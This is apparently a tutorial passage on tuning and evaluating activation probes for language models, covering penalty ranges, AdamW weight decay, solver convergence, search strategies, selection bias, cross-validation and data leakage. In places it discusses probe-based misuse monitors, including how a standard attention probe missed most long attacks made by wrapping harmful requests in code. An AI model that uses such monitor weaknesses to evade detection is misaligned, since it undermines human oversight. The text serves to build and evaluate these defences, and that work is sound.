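Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared five kinds of probe on 113 datasets, with up to 1,024 training examples each and ten settings per method. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, used probes to find where a model represents its answer to a multiple-choice question. The table lists both papers' ranges beside those of two teams from earlier sections.

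| Source | Probe | Values tried | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Logistic regression | C: ten values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ | Penalty is 1/C |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | MLP | 1 to 3 hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units; learning rate: five values from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²; decay: five values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² | Adam optimiser; decay under scikit-learn's name, alpha |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Logistic regression | C: eight values from 10⁻³ to 10⁴ | scikit-learn's C |
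| Tyagi and Heimersheim | Attention | Learning rate: six values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻²; decay: five values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² | Weight decay in PyTorch |
| EleutherAI | Attention, mean, last token | Decay: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | Weight decay; AdamW for attention, LBFGS for the others |
| Wong and colleagues | Logistic regression | C: 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 | scikit-learn's C |

The decay values in the table are not all the same quantity. Scikit-learn's MLP multiplies a penalty inside the loss by alpha and divides it by the number of examples. AdamW applies its decay outside the loss, as explained in the section on AdamW below.

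With 1,200 texts, Kantamneni and colleagues' range for C corresponds to a λ between 0.000000008 and 83, and Wong and colleagues' to a λ between 0.00028 and 8.3. The first range spans ten powers of ten and the second about four and a half. A wide search is useful partly because the right C depends on the scale of the inputs, which differs between models and layers. For the eleven penalty strengths in the running example, C can take each power of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, a range that includes every value of C in the table. At two seconds per fit, all eleven take 22 seconds for one layer and one aggregation.

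### Spacing, edges and plateaus

Penalty values should be a constant factor apart, because the ratio between them is what matters. Eleven evenly spaced values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ would jump from 0.00001 to about 10,000, skipping every value of C likely to be useful. A factor of ten is fine for a first pass. If the best value beats its neighbours by more than the noise, a second pass can try values about three times larger and three times smaller than the best one.

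When the best value in a sweep is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie beyond it. Wong and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict, from the activation at the end of each answer option, whether the model would pick that option. They tuned C by ten-fold cross-validation, and the probes they report use C = 0.0001, the lowest of the seven values they tried. A lower value might have worked better, but four of the seven were between 0.1 and 3, above the values used for either this set or their other set, which predicted the winning option among four and used C = 0.01. Their conclusions rest mostly on how performance changes with layer and token position, so a better C could have changed the scores but probably not the conclusions.

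If the best value is at the edge of the range, the remedy is to extend the range past that edge by two powers of ten, and to repeat this until the score falls or levels off. AUROC must eventually do one or the other, because a logistic regression approaches a known limit at each end of the range.

At the strong-penalty end, the limit is the difference-of-means probe. Setting the derivative of scikit-learn's expression to zero gives

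w = C × Σ (y_i − p_i) x_i.

When C is tiny the weights are tiny too, and every p_i is close to the share of positives, which is ½ in the running example. Each positive text then contributes +½ x_i to the sum and each negative text contributes −½ x_i. With 600 texts in each class,

w ≈ 300 × C × (average positive activation − average negative activation).

AUROC ignores the length of w, so the score settles at that of a difference-of-means probe on the same inputs. This also provides a free check on the code. If the logistic regression at the smallest C and the difference-of-means probe have clearly different AUROCs, then either C is still too large or the two probes are reading different data. (The argument assumes an offset that the penalty leaves alone.)

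When the penalty is weak, the probe has enough parameters to separate the training classes perfectly. As C rises, its weights keep growing, but their direction settles on the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. AUROC levels off here too, so there is no reason to search even higher values of C, which only make the fits slower.

A range is wide enough once the score has flattened or begun to fall at both ends. Trying only one step on either side of a value that worked elsewhere is riskier. Ying and colleagues, for example, ended with a penalty 10,000 times weaker than the one they started with.

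Most curves also have a flat top. Suppose the validation AUROCs at C = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 are 0.861, 0.868, 0.866 and 0.845 (invented figures). Probes with neighbouring penalties rank texts very similarly, so suppose their scores have a correlation of 0.98. The formula used earlier to compare two layers gives a standard error of about 0.004 for a difference. The AUROCs at 0.01 and 0.1 are effectively tied, the one at 0.001 is probably a little worse, and the one at 1 is clearly worse. Trying ten more values between 0.01 and 0.1 is unlikely to find a better probe, and it adds ten more chances for a probe to score highest by luck. C = 0.01 is a reasonable choice because the score stays high on both sides of it.

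A single high score between two low ones in a sweep over C is suspect, because the solution of a penalised logistic regression changes smoothly with C. Such a spike usually means that the solver stopped early on one of the fits or that the validation set is very small.

### What weight decay does in AdamW

Attention and MLP probes have no solver that is sure to find their best weights, and most people train them with AdamW. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, m and v, which both start at zero. With Kramár and colleagues' settings for these averages, step t goes as follows.

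1. Compute the gradient g, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases.
2. Update the average gradient: m ← 0.9m + 0.1g.
3. Update the average squared gradient: v ← 0.999v + 0.001g².
4. Correct both for having started at zero: m̂ = m / (1 − 0.9ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − 0.999ᵗ).
5. Update the weight: w ← (1 − ηδ)w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Here η is the learning rate, δ is the weight decay, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor (1 − ηδ) shrinks every weight by the same small proportion at each step, whatever the gradient. An older method, Adam with an L2 penalty, adds the penalty to the gradient in the first of these steps, so the later division by √v̂ weakens the penalty for weights with large gradients. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter separated the decay from the gradient, which is why people call AdamW's decay "decoupled".

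Over T steps, decay alone multiplies a weight by

(1 − ηδ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−ηδT).

The effect of weight decay depends on the product of the learning rate, the decay value and the number of training steps, so a decay value means little without the other two. Kramár and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay of 0.003 and 1,000 steps as their general settings. The product is 0.0003, so decay removes about 0.03% of a weight over the whole of training. The percentages in the next table are calculated in the same way from other published settings, and none is an experimental result.

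| Settings | Learning rate | Decay | Steps | Total shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, general settings | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 0.03% |
| Bajwa and Poesio, attention probe | 0.005 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.1% |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim, largest values in the sweep | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 (assumed) | 1% |
| EleutherAI, largest decay | 0.001 (assumed) | 0.1 | 500 | 5% |

In a sweep over weight decays of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03 at Kramár and colleagues' other settings, the weights would shrink by a total of only 0.003%, 0.03% and 0.3%. Any difference in validation score among the three would almost certainly be noise. Shrinking the weights by even 10% would require a decay of about 1, roughly 350 times the published value.

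It makes more sense to choose the total shrinkage first and calculate the weight decay from it. The total depends on the learning rate multiplied by the decay and the number of steps. Products of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 shrink a weight that receives no gradient from the loss by about 1%, 10% and 63%. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, these correspond to decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If the sweep also varies the learning rate, the decay should change with it to keep the product fixed, or the effects of the two settings become hard to separate in the results.

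### Learning rate and training length

If decay does so little, what keeps these probes from overfitting? Often it is the limited distance their weights can travel. AdamW divides the average gradient by its typical size, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at most in each step. Over a whole run it can move by roughly

learning rate × number of steps.

That is 0.1 for Kramár and colleagues' general settings and 1.0 for Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe. Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting on validation data despite 1,000 passes over the training set. This is consistent with the weights having moved little during training, though other explanations are possible.

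Limiting how far the weights can move during training is a form of regularisation, but it holds back large weights more than small ones. Suppose two inputs on the same scale have best weights of 0.05 and 2, and both weights start at zero. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, the first weight has reached 0.05 but the second has reached only about 0.1. The second weight is then only twice the first, instead of 40 times as large. How the probe ranks the texts depends on this ratio, so stopping early can lower AUROC as well as leave the probabilities too close to 0.5. The second weight needs about 20,000 steps at that learning rate, or 400 at 0.005.

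A sweep over learning rates with a fixed number of steps also varies how close each probe gets to convergence. If the largest learning rate gives the best result, the probes with smaller rates probably had not finished training. Doubling the number of steps tests this explanation. If it is right, the smaller rates will then give similar results.

Early stopping can hide the same problem. Tyagi and Heimersheim's default attention probe trains for up to 100 epochs (passes over the data), with a patience of 10 and a minimum improvement of 0.005. These settings usually mean that training ends after ten epochs without the loss improving by at least 0.005. At a low learning rate, the loss might start at 0.69 and fall by 0.0004 per epoch, or 0.004 in ten epochs. The rule would end that run after about ten epochs, with the probe still close to guessing. Anyone who sweeps learning rates down to 0.00001,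 as they did, needs a smaller threshold or a longer patience for the slow runs.

A reasonable first sweep for an attention probe tries learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, training for at most a few thousand steps. The researcher should save the training loss at regular intervals and check the loss curves before looking at any validation scores. A run stopped too early if its loss was still falling at the last step, and its learning rate was too high if the loss jumped up and down.

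### A linear probe that lost to logistic regression

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues report that a linear probe and a logistic regression got different scores on the same inputs, although they are the same model and should score the same. On public datasets covering ethics, truthfulness and news topics, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B model, their own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while the logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues' earlier study had 0.944.

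Kramár and colleagues blame their training setup. They had tuned the learning rate, batch size and regularisation for attention probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the linear probe, and put the linear probe through the same process. They sensibly used the earlier study's logistic regression as their linear baseline for these datasets.

The average hides how uneven the damage was.

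| Dataset | Linear probe | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| News: technology | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| News: entertainment | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| News: politics | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Deontology | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Both probes also scored 1.00 at recognising short descriptions. A researcher who tested the training code only on news topics would have found nothing wrong with it. On virtue ethics, the same code would have made it look as if the model barely represents a concept that another linear probe could detect almost perfectly.

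The paper's text gives the logistic regression's median as 0.944, but its table of results by dataset gives 0.951. Kramár and colleagues describe 12 datasets and the table has nine, which may account for the difference. The gap between the two probes is similar with either median, at 0.13 or 0.14. It is also unclear whether these runs used the learning rate of 0.0001 and the 1,000 steps. The paper lists these values as general settings alongside its cyber-misuse data, and for the public datasets it mentions only that the linear probe shared the training infrastructure of the other probes. If they did apply, each weight could move by only about 0.1, which would fit the diagnosis that the probe had not finished training.

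Token aggregation could also explain the result, either alone or together with training. Kramár and colleagues define their linear probe as an average over all tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token. That choice alone can reverse a comparison, as the previous section showed, and some of these datasets may put the deciding words at the end. Fitting a logistic regression to the averaged activations would separate the two causes and take seconds per dataset.

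The same settings may also have hurt the linear probe's performance in Kramár and colleagues' main experiments on cyber-misuse, where it is again one of the baselines that the new designs beat.

### Solving linear probes to convergence

EleutherAI found a similar effect with the aggregation held fixed. Its mean probes did better when trained with LBFGS than with AdamW. The LBFGS optimiser uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope of the loss changes, so it can take long steps where the loss is nearly flat. It needs the whole training set at every step, which is practical for 1,200 vectors.

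The eight-head attention probe also looked better against mean probes trained with the weaker optimiser, beating all of the AdamW ones but only most of the LBFGS ones. EleutherAI's post doesn't give a learning rate, so a better-tuned AdamW might have matched LBFGS. LBFGS usually doesn't need this tuning, which is itself a reason to use it.

In principle, the optimiser should make no difference to a linear probe. The logistic loss is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With an L2 penalty, the loss has exactly one minimum, and any method that reaches it finds the same weights. If two optimisers give different probes for the same data and objective, at least one of them has stopped too soon. A linear probe should therefore be solved to convergence with a standard solver, even when the rest of the project uses AdamW. This is worth the effort because linear probes are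 hard to beat. Logistic regression had the highest test AUROC on more of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets than any of the other four methods.

A solver can reach its iteration limit before it converges. Scikit-learn's default limit is 100. Bajwa and Poesio raised it to 1,000 for their linear probes, as did Tyagi and Heimersheim, and Wong and colleagues raised it to 5,000. The weakest penalties need the most iterations, because their solutions have the largest weights and lie furthest from the starting point. A low limit therefore stops those fits early, so the right-hand end of the C curve shows the effect of the limit instead of the penalty.

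Several checks are quick to run:

- Save the number of iterations for every fit and flag any that equals the limit. scikit-learn prints a warning when this happens, but people tend to silence warnings in a sweep of 1,056 fits.
- Compute both sides of w = C × Σ (y_i − p_i) x_i. At the solution they are equal, so a difference of more than about 1% of the length of w means that the solver has further to go.
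- Average the probe's probabilities over the training texts. With an unpenalised offset, the average at the solution equals the share of positives, which is 0.5 in the running example.
- Refit a few configurations with ten times the iterations and a stricter stopping tolerance. If AUROC changes in the third decimal place, the original fits had not converged.

The third check needs some care, because solvers treat the offset differently. The lbfgs solver in scikit-learn leaves it out of the penalty, while liblinear, which Tyagi and Heimersheim used, includes it, so the two give slightly different weights even at full convergence. Bajwa and Poesio fit no offset, so the third check doesn't apply to their probes. Anyone comparing AdamW with a solver should also set AdamW's decay to zero and put the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² in the loss, with λ = 1/(Cn), because otherwise the two methods have different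 solutions.

If a probe won't converge with a very weak penalty, the easiest fix is to drop that penalty value from the sweep. The probe's direction has usually settled by the time the penalty is that weak, and a somewhat stronger penalty gives much the same AUROC in less time.

There is no such guarantee for attention and MLP probes, because their losses aren't convex and different starting weights can lead to different probes. The section on seeds covers how much this matters. You can still check a single-layer attention probe's training by comparing it with a mean probe. The attention probe can imitate a mean probe, so it can fit the training data at least as well. If its final training loss, excluding any penalty, is higher than that of a converged mean probe, it needs more steps or a different learning rate.

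### Grid search and random search

A grid search tries every combination of the listed values. A random search draws each setting independently from its range and stops after a chosen number of draws. Kantamneni and colleagues used both. They searched a grid for their three methods with a single setting, including logistic regression, and drew at random for MLPs, with four settings, and for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, with eight. Their MLP ranges allow

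3 depths × 3 widths × 5 learning rates × 5 decays = 225 combinations,

of which they tried ten for each dataset.

How many draws are enough? Call the best-scoring 5% of the search space the target. One draw misses it with probability 0.95, and N independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95ᴺ. For 60 draws,

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954,

so there is a 95% chance that at least one lands in the target. The number of settings doesn't appear in the formula, and 60 draws do as well with eight settings as with two. Ten draws have about a 40% chance. This suggests that Kantamneni and colleagues' MLPs might have done somewhat better with a longer search, unless many of the 225 combinations perform about equally well.

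Sixty random draws give about a 95% chance of trying a configuration from the best 5% of the space, but that configuration may still be mediocre if good ones are rare. If only 1% of the space is good, 60 draws have a 45% chance of including a good configuration, and reaching 95% takes 299 draws. More draws don't help if the best values lie outside the ranges. These probabilities also cover only the chance of trying a good configuration, which can still be hard to identify from noisy validation scores.

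The main argument for random search, from James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio's 2012 paper *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, is that usually only a few settings matter and nobody knows beforehand which ones. For example, a full grid over Tyagi and Heimersheim's ranges for the attention probe, with six learning rates and five decays, takes 30 fits. If decay has almost no effect, as the arithmetic above suggests for short runs, the grid tests the same six learning rates five times each. Thirty random draws would test 30 different learning rates.

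Random draws need the same logarithmic scale as a grid. Drawing a number u uniformly between −4 and −2 and setting the learning rate to 10ᵘ gives values between 0.0001 and 0.01, with about half below 0.001. Drawing the learning rate itself uniformly from that range would put about 91% of the values above 0.001 and leave few draws below it.

A grid is enough when there are one or two numerical settings and each fit is quick. The penalty of a logistic regression is the clearest case. Plotting the results for eleven penalty values as a curve makes it easy to see whether the best value is at the edge of the range or on a plateau, which is much harder to see with randomly sampled values. Layers and aggregation methods also suit a grid, because there are few of them and the researcher usually wants a result for each.

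In the running example, this means keeping the full grid of 1,056 fits for the logistic regression. An attention probe needs settings for learning rate, decay, training length and perhaps number of heads, so 60 random draws at each of two or three promising layers are a better use of time. If the best draws cluster near one end of a range, the researcher can widen the range and draw again, as with a grid.

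## Picking a configuration without overstating its performance

After a sweep, most researchers take the configuration with the highest validation score. This is usually a reasonable choice, although selecting the highest score biases it upward. The size of this bias depends on how many configurations the researcher tried, how many validation texts they used, and how similarly the configurations rank those texts.

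### How large selection bias gets

Suppose 100 configurations all have a true AUROC of 0.90, so it makes no difference which one the researcher picks. Their validation scores still differ, because 400 validation texts are only a sample. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the size of this sampling error. With P positives, N negatives and a true AUROC of A,

variance = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N),

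where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For A = 0.90, Q₁ is 0.8182, Q₂ is 0.8526 and A² is 0.81. With 200 texts in each class,

variance = [0.09 + 199 × 0.0082 + 199 × 0.0426] / 40,000 ≈ 0.000255.

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.016. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the 100 errors were independent, the winner would look too good by about

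2.51 × 0.016 ≈ 0.040.

They aren't independent, because every configuration faces the same 400 texts. Suppose again that any two errors have a correlation of 0.9. Then 90% of the variance comes from an error that all the configurations share, which raises or lowers every score equally and can't affect which one wins. Only the other 10% differs between configurations, and it has a standard deviation of 0.016 × √0.1 ≈ 0.005. The bias is therefore about

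2.51 × 0.005 ≈ 0.013.

The same steps give the bias for other sweep sizes.

| Configurations | Average maximum, in standard deviations | Bias if errors are independent | Bias if errors correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 1,056 | 3.26 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

Going from 100 configurations to 1,056 adds only 0.003 to the bias in the last column. Using four times as many validation texts would halve that bias. The actual bias in the running example is probably below 0.016, since many of the 1,056 configurations perform too poorly to be selected and neighbouring penalty strengths give almost the same probe.

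The shared error doesn't cause selection bias, but it still makes the winner's score uncertain by about 0.015 in either direction.

Noise affects which configuration is chosen as well as its reported score. If one configuration had a true AUROC of 0.91 and the other 99 had 0.90, the better one would win only about a third of the time. Choosing one of the others would lower the true AUROC by just 0.01, so in a sweep like this the error in the reported score is usually larger than the loss in probe performance. In a 2010 paper, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot argued more generally that a search can overfit the validation score much as training overfits the training data, and that the bias can be as large as the differences between methods that people are trying to measure.

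### Test sets, cross-validation and nested cross-validation

The simplest remedy is to score the winner once on the 400 test texts and report that score, which has a standard error of 0.016 but no selection bias. If the researcher dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same texts, the test set becomes a second validation set, and reporting the better score reintroduces selection bias.

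Cross-validation makes the choice more reliable. With five folds, the researcher merges the 1,200 training and 400 validation texts, scores each fifth with a probe trained on the rest, and averages the five AUROCs. Pooling the raw scores is riskier because the five probes' scores are on different scales. All 1,600 texts serve for validation, so the standard error falls from 0.016 to 0.008 and the selection bias also halves. The researcher still needs the test set, because the highest cross-validated score is the best of many and therefore still biased upward.

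*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends nested cross-validation for estimating performance when there are too few texts to set any aside for testing. An outer loop holds out one part of the data at a time. The researcher runs the whole search on the remaining parts, using an inner cross-validation to pick a configuration, then scores that configuration once on the held-out part. With K outer folds, L inner folds and n configurations, this takes K × L × n fits, not counting refits of the winners (*RobustModelMaker*, 2026).

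| Method | Fits in the running example | Time at two seconds a fit |
|---|---|---|
| One validation split | 1,056 | 35 minutes |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5,280 | 2.9 hours |
| Nested, five outer and three inner folds | 15,840 | 8.8 hours |

With 400 test texts available, nine hours of nested cross-validation would be hard to justify. With 200 texts in total, it makes much more sense. A test set of 40 would have a standard error of about 0.051, while nested cross-validation scores all 200 texts and brings this down to roughly 0.023. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because the outer folds share training data.)

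The nested score measures the whole procedure of searching and fitting, since the search may select a different configuration in each outer fold. To produce the final probe, the researcher runs the search once more on all the data. If the search selects very different layers across the outer folds, the best layer can't be determined from the data, and any claim about where the model represents something should reflect that uncertainty.

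*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that nesting is usually unnecessary for choosing between methods, as distinct from estimating their performance. According to the paper, reusing the tuning scores does little harm to the choice if they are inflated by similar amounts for all the candidates, but can favour a method whose score is inflated more. For a sweep over one type of probe, ordinary cross-validation and a separate test set are therefore enough.

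In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how language models represent whether an answer is correct, using probes that read activations reduced to a few dimensions. To check their results, they compared nested cross-validation, which searched over ten possible numbers of dimensions, with ordinary cross-validation fixed at eight dimensions on two models. The ordinary score was 0.005 higher on Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower on GPT-2-Large, and they conclude that selection doesn't inflate their results.

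This is weak evidence because the bias comes from choosing the best of ten scores, and a score at a fixed setting isn't chosen that way. Comparing the best inner score with the outer score would have been a more direct check. Eight dimensions also seems to have been a poor setting for GPT-2-Large, which may explain why the nested search scored higher. In the paper's main sweep, the model's AUROC peaked at 0.791 with three dimensions and was 0.741 with eight.

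Another option, the one-standard-error rule, needs no extra fits. It picks the simplest configuration whose score is within one standard error of the best. Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced it for decision trees in 1984. Suppose the invented AUROCs from the previous section (0.861, 0.868, 0.866 and 0.845 for C = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) came from five-fold cross-validation. The standard error is about 0.009, so scores above 0.859 qualify. The rule picks C = 0.001, the simplest of the qualifying configurations because it has the strongest penalty.

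Scores for neighbouring penalties share most of their error, so for probes it is better to apply the one-standard-error rule with the standard error of the difference between scores. If the scores correlate at 0.98, that standard error is only about 0.002, so C = 0.001 is clearly worse than C = 0.01 and the rule picks C = 0.01. The researcher should decide beforehand what counts as simpler, such as a stronger penalty, one layer instead of several, or mean pooling instead of attention pooling. The rule makes the choice more stable, but the chosen configuration still needs a test score.

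### A scheme that depends on the amount of data

Kantamneni and colleagues chose hyperparameters for training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, so they used different selection methods for different sizes.

| Training examples | Score used to choose the setting |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 | AUROC on the training examples themselves |
| 4 to 12 | Leave-two-out: train on all but two examples, score those two, and repeat |
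| 13 to 128 | 6-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | One split, 80% for training and 20% for validation |

The smallest training sets provide almost no information for choosing C. When a logistic regression is trained on one positive and one negative text, the solution is w = C × Σ (y_i − p_i) x_i, and an unpenalised offset makes the two values of (y_i − p_i) sum to zero. So w always points from the negative activation to the positive one, and every C ranks new texts in the same order. With three texts, C can change the direction, but nearly every C separates the training texts perfectly. The ten candidates then tie at 1.0, and the choice depends on how the code breaks ties.

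Leave-two-out has the same problem with four texts. Computing AUROC requires one held-out text from each class, which leaves one from each class for training, and every C again gives the same ranking. A validation score can distinguish between penalties only with about five texts or more. With fewer, a fixed default is just as good and easier to explain.

Holding out one text from each class keeps the share of positives in the training data constant, while leaving out one text at a time does not. Suppose there are six positives and six negatives, and a probe ignores the text and outputs the share of positives in its training data. When a positive is held out, the share is 5/11, or 0.45. When a negative is held out, it is 6/11, or 0.55. Every negative then scores above every positive, so the pooled AUROC is 0. A probe with a very strong penalty behaves much like this one, so leave-one-out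 can make strong penalties look worse than they are. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) studies this problem, including when tuning the penalty of a logistic regression, and finds that nested cross-validation doesn't remove it.

The scheme also loses precision abruptly when it switches methods as the dataset grows. With 12 balanced texts, leave-two-out gives 36 pairs of one positive and one negative to compare. With 13 texts, 6-fold cross-validation has about two texts in each fold and gives only about seven pairs. A larger drop in precision comes at 129 texts. Six-fold cross-validation on 128 texts validates on all of them, with a standard error of about 0.028 at an AUROC of 0.90. An 80/20 split of 129 texts validates on only 26, and the standard error rises to about 0.064. The split would need 640 texts to validate on 128. For logistic regressions on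 a few hundred texts, cross-validation is still the better choice, since the extra fits take seconds.

These weaknesses may have given some probes worse settings than necessary, but they don't inflate the scores Kantamneni and colleagues report, because those scores come from separate test sets of at least 100 examples, and 1,945 on average.

### Keeping related texts together

All of these methods assume that the held-out texts are new to the probe, which may not be true if the dataset was built from templates and paraphrases, as probe datasets often are. Suppose the 2,000 texts in the running example were 500 originals with three paraphrases each. After a random split, a validation text would have about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of having at least one other version of the same original among the 1,200 training texts. A probe that had memorised the topic of each text would then score well,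 and the sweep would favour weak penalties because they make memorising easier.

Splitting contrast pairs between the training and validation sets can lower the validation score and push the sweep towards regularisation penalties that are too strong. The two texts in a pair share most of their content but have opposite labels, so a probe that has memorised the content of the training text will tend to misclassify the other one.

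The solution in both cases is to assign whole groups to folds. Bajwa and Poesio kept both members of each pair in the same fold when they chose a layer by cross-validation. Cho and colleagues grouped their outer folds by question, so no question appeared in both the training and test data. They didn't group the inner folds of their nested check, which may have affected the number of dimensions selected but didn't contaminate the outer score.

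Grouping also shows how much independent data there is. If the four paraphrases in each group always get the same score, 400 validation texts carry as much information as 100, and the standard error at an AUROC of 0.90 is 0.032 instead of 0.016. Anyone who estimates uncertainty by resampling should resample whole groups.

Duplicates can be harder to spot when a dataset reuses texts in a longer form. Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by surrounding short harmful requests with code. Of the 2,147 prompts they checked, 1,711 contained a request that matched their short training data. They excluded these, which left 436 for a clean evaluation. An exact comparison of whole prompts would have found no duplicates, so the check has to compare the reused text within them.

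Selecting inputs before splitting the data also causes a leak, which is serious because the selection uses the labels. Suppose the activations were 4,096 independent columns of noise, and a researcher kept the 16 columns whose averages differed most between the classes across all 1,600 texts. Cross-validation on those columns would give an AUROC of about 0.67, although the true value is 0.5. *RobustModelMaker* advises selecting inputs separately within each training fold.

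### Choices made on test data

The researcher must also choose a threshold. Suppose they set it at the third-highest score among 200 validation negatives, so that two, or 1%, score above it. The chance that a new negative from the same source scores above it is 3/201, or about 1.5%, because the new score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. In about nine cases out of ten, the true false positive rate will be between 0.4% and 3.1%. Setting the threshold on test negatives instead would hide this uncertainty, because the false positive rate on the test set would then be exactly 1%. It is better to apply the validation threshold unchanged to the test set and report both the recall and the false positive rate.

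Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their individual probes on validation data. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. They swept its thresholds and plotted the results on test data, which they argue is acceptable because they sweep only one parameter. That argument is reasonable for the shape of the curve, but the lowest point is the best of many test results, so it will slightly overstate the cascade's performance.

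Choosing a layer on test data overstates performance more than choosing a threshold that way, because performance varies more between layers than between neighbouring thresholds. In the study of brain-recording networks from the first section, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak by 0.034 on average.

A setting borrowed from another study can also leak a little information about the test data. Tyagi and Heimersheim used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because it was the best layer in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. That study's 113 datasets include a spam text message dataset that Tyagi and Heimersheim used as a test on unfamiliar data. One dataset among 113 can hardly have determined the best layer, so the overlap probably did no harm. The risk would be greater if the layer came from a study of two or three datasets.

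Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. They used average test AUROC to choose the autoencoder and the number of features to keep. They call this "a slight leakage of test data" and point out that they relied on trends across many datasets. The leak also matters less because it favours the sparse-autoencoder probes, which still failed to beat the ordinary ones overall.

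### Validation data that differ from deployment data

Selection bias is often a smaller problem than a change in the data. Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high-stakes situations scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower in AUROC on conversations from a new source than on held-out texts like those used in training. This drop is more than ten times the selection bias calculated above for 1,056 configurations, and cross-validation on the original texts could not have revealed it.

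Kantamneni and colleagues stopped using validation scores to choose between methods when they knew the validation data were misleading, either because they had flipped some of the labels or because the test texts came from a different distribution. One feature in their study detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after they translated the texts into French. That feature would have ranked near the top on an English validation set.

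Kramár and colleagues' results show how this can affect the choice of a probe. In their data overview, the validation split includes only two of the nine kinds of error: false alarms on short ordinary prompts and missed short attacks. The table gives test results for a standard attention probe and for one of their new designs, which computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest average.

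| Probe | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention in windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Their metric weights these false alarms ten times as heavily as misses. On the short texts alone, the weighted error is 1.2% for the standard attention probe and 1.4% for the windowed one. Someone who had only short texts would therefore have picked the standard probe, which misses almost nine in ten long attacks.

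Even a few dozen deployment-like texts are worth adding to the validation set, because they can reveal a failure of this size. With several data sources, the researcher can keep one whole source for testing and choose the configuration by its average or worst score across the others. Kramár and colleagues drew validation and test data from different distributions to avoid tuning thresholds to the test distribution. This makes the test score a better predictor of performance on unfamiliar data, but it also makes it harder to tell from validation scores which probe will do best on the test.

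### When there are only a few positives

Suppose the validation set has five positives and 200 negatives. At an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.093. With 10,000 negatives, it is still 0.092, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the positives. If two configurations have errors that correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference between their AUROCs is about 0.04. Few sensible settings differ by more than that, and the five positives would be more useful for training.

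Tyagi and Heimersheim simulate this situation in their main experiments, which compare balanced training sets with sets that have many more negatives. They fixed every hyperparameter beforehand, including a learning rate of 0.0005 for attention probes. Their results therefore show how well someone with so few positives could do with these defaults, but not how good the defaults are.

Their additional sweep chose C by cross-validation on a separate, balanced pool of examples. The number of positives shown on the plots excludes that pool, so a probe listed as having five positives could have a penalty tuned on many more. The sweep can show whether extra negatives still help when C is well chosen, but not what a researcher with only five positives, and so no such pool, would achieve by tuning. Choosing C on balanced data may also favour the balanced probes, because of the link between C and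 the number of texts that the previous section described.

A researcher with few positive examples can tune on a related task that has plenty of labels, then reuse those settings. They can also average the scores of several reasonable configurations instead of choosing one. The negatives are still useful for setting a threshold. With 1,750 held-out negatives, the researcher can estimate the false positive rate quite precisely, even though recall remains largely unknown.

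### Which score to select on

AUROC is the least noisy of the common metrics because it uses every pair of positive and negative texts. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is more relevant to monitoring, but it is much noisier. With 200 positives and a true recall of 0.60, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035, before counting the uncertainty in the threshold. This is more than twice the 0.016 for AUROC, so picking the configuration with the highest recall will overstate its performance more than picking by AUROC would.

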